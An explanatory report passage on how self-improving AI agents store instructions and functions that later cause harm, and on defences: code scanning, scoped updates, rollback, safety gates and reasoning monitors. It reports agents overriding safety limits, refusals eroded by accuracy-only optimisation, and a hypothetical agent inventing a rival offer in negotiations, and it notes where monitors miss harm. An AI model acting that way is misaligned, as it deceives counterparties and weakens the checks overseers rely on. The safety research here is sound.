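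Das and colleagues acknowledge that the failures they found may not be representative. They also point out that their comparison shows the effect of all the agent's updates together. To prove that one instruction or function caused a failure, they would need an agent that differed only in that update.

SEABench is still good evidence that ordinary requests can lead agents to write rules and functions that later cause harm. Its published updates are specific enough to inspect, and several contain an obvious mistake, such as treating a requirement for approval as permission to proceed.

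### Checking functions before storing and reusing them

Shao and colleagues propose scanning every new function for known security weaknesses before the agent stores it. A second language model would check the function again each time before the agent used it for a new task. They tested neither measure, but their results suggest what each could achieve.

About half of the unsafe outcomes in the experiment came from faulty functions, which a scanner might catch, and the rest came from unsafe use of sound functions. Even a perfect scanner would therefore have left an average unsafe rate of about 31 per cent. It would probably not have flagged the function that removed names and phone numbers, because that code contains no known weakness.

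The check at reuse could catch that case if the second model were given the medical table and told who would receive it. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, whose reminder lowered the average rate of unsafe reuse only from 43 to 35 per cent. A separate model might do better because it would not also be carrying out the task, but every reuse would need another model call.

### Limiting where an update applies

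An easier safeguard is to save the assumption along with the update. The privacy function's description could limit its use to customer tables in which names and phone numbers are the only identifying columns. The code could also enforce this by stopping with an error when it finds a column it doesn't recognise. The agent would then have to decide what to do about postal codes, instead of leaving them in without noticing.

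The same applies to instructions. Many of the harmful instructions in SEABench contained words such as "always" or "all future". A narrower instruction, such as "Include the member ID on forms sent to the insurer", would have helped with the paperwork without affecting messages to friends.

But some rules should be broad. Das and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna often wrote updates that strengthened safety in a narrow setting but gave it less weight elsewhere. It seems sensible to limit permissions to the situation where the agent learned them, and to apply safeguards everywhere unless a person makes an exception. For example, the hiking function should have hidden the booking references by default.

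### Rolling back a harmful update

If an update causes harm, a developer who has kept earlier versions of the agent can restore the last one known to be safe. But someone has to notice the problem first, and restoring an earlier version can't unsend a message or undo a breach of a patient's privacy. Shao and colleagues therefore also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions.

A developer must also find every place where the agent stored the lesson. On Moltbook, Liu and colleagues' agents stored what they learned in places including new notes, log files, skills, and changes to Python code and their core instructions. Restoring a function to its earlier version would not remove an instruction to do the same thing by hand.

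### Testing safety as well as accuracy

A program that accepts updates could require two results instead of one. If $A$ is the agent's accuracy and $S$ is the share of safety tests it passes, the program would keep an update only if

$$A_{\text{new}} > A_{\text{old}} \quad \text{and} \quad S_{\text{new}} \ge S_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for a small amount of random variation.

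Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment supports this rule. AFlow selected the workflow by accuracy alone, and the researchers discovered that refusals had fallen from 58 to nine only when they ran the safety test afterwards. Running the same test before accepting the workflow would have revealed the problem. But a program that tries many updates against the same safety tests will eventually accept a bad one that passes by luck.

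The tests also have to match the kind of harm an update could cause. Requests for malware would not reveal the fault in the privacy function, because that function does not affect whether the agent refuses them. A useful test would ask the agent to prepare a table with unfamiliar columns for a recipient who should not be able to identify anyone in it.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitoring program can check it for signs of trouble. Das and colleagues examined 480 records of reasoning by Kimi K2.5. Agents that had learned from experience kept an unsupported claim in 69.6 per cent of their records, compared with 43.3 per cent for agents that had not. The agents that had learned also overrode a safety limit more often, in 39.2 per cent of their records compared with 20.8 per cent.

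The researchers then built a monitor that flags suspicious patterns and uses another language model to check whether the risk remains in the agent's final plan. On 192 records not used to build it, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

Monitoring the agent's reasoning caught about 90 per cent of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory procedures, but only 54.8 per cent of those that followed changes to functions and skills. When the fault is in the code, the reasoning may show only a harmless-looking plan to call a function. Das and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the agent's output as well.

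False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where far fewer outputs would be harmful than the 41 per cent in the test. If only 100 of every 10,000 outputs were harmful, the monitor would, at the same rates, catch about 71 of them and wrongly flag about 960 safe ones. A person would then have to read roughly 15 flagged outputs to find one harmful one.

The monitor also needs the full reasoning, which many companies don't reveal. Grok 4.3's reasoning was encrypted, and GPT-5.6 Luna provided only short summaries, which gave much less consistent results.

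### The gap in Agent-Pro and the AgentOptimizer

Unlike many systems, Agent-Pro and the AgentOptimizer test an update before they keep it. But Agent-Pro measures only the chips it wins, and the AgentOptimizer measures only the share of training problems solved. These tests are reasonable for card games and mathematics, where a bad update does little harm, but they would be inadequate for work that affects other people.

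Agent-Pro, using GPT-4, learned to bluff, which is a normal part of poker. If a developer used the same method to train an agent to negotiate with suppliers, the agent might learn an instruction to invent a rival offer. Its payoff would rise in the replay and in the evaluation games, so the program would keep the instruction. A safety test would have to check whether the agent's statements to the supplier were true, because nobody could tell this from the final price.

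The AgentOptimizer could store the privacy function in the same way. If all 20 training tasks involved ordinary customer tables, the function would pass them all, and roll-back would not remove it. The optimizer is also prompted to write general functions that work on other problems. This makes code easier to reuse, but it encourages names and descriptions broader than what the training tasks have tested.

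The AgentOptimizer already reruns its training problems after each update, so a developer could add safety tests at the same point. Adding 160 tests to 20 training problems would make each evaluation nine times as long if each test took about as long as a problem. Running the tests only on updates that improved accuracy would save much of that time, since the program would reject the other updates anyway.
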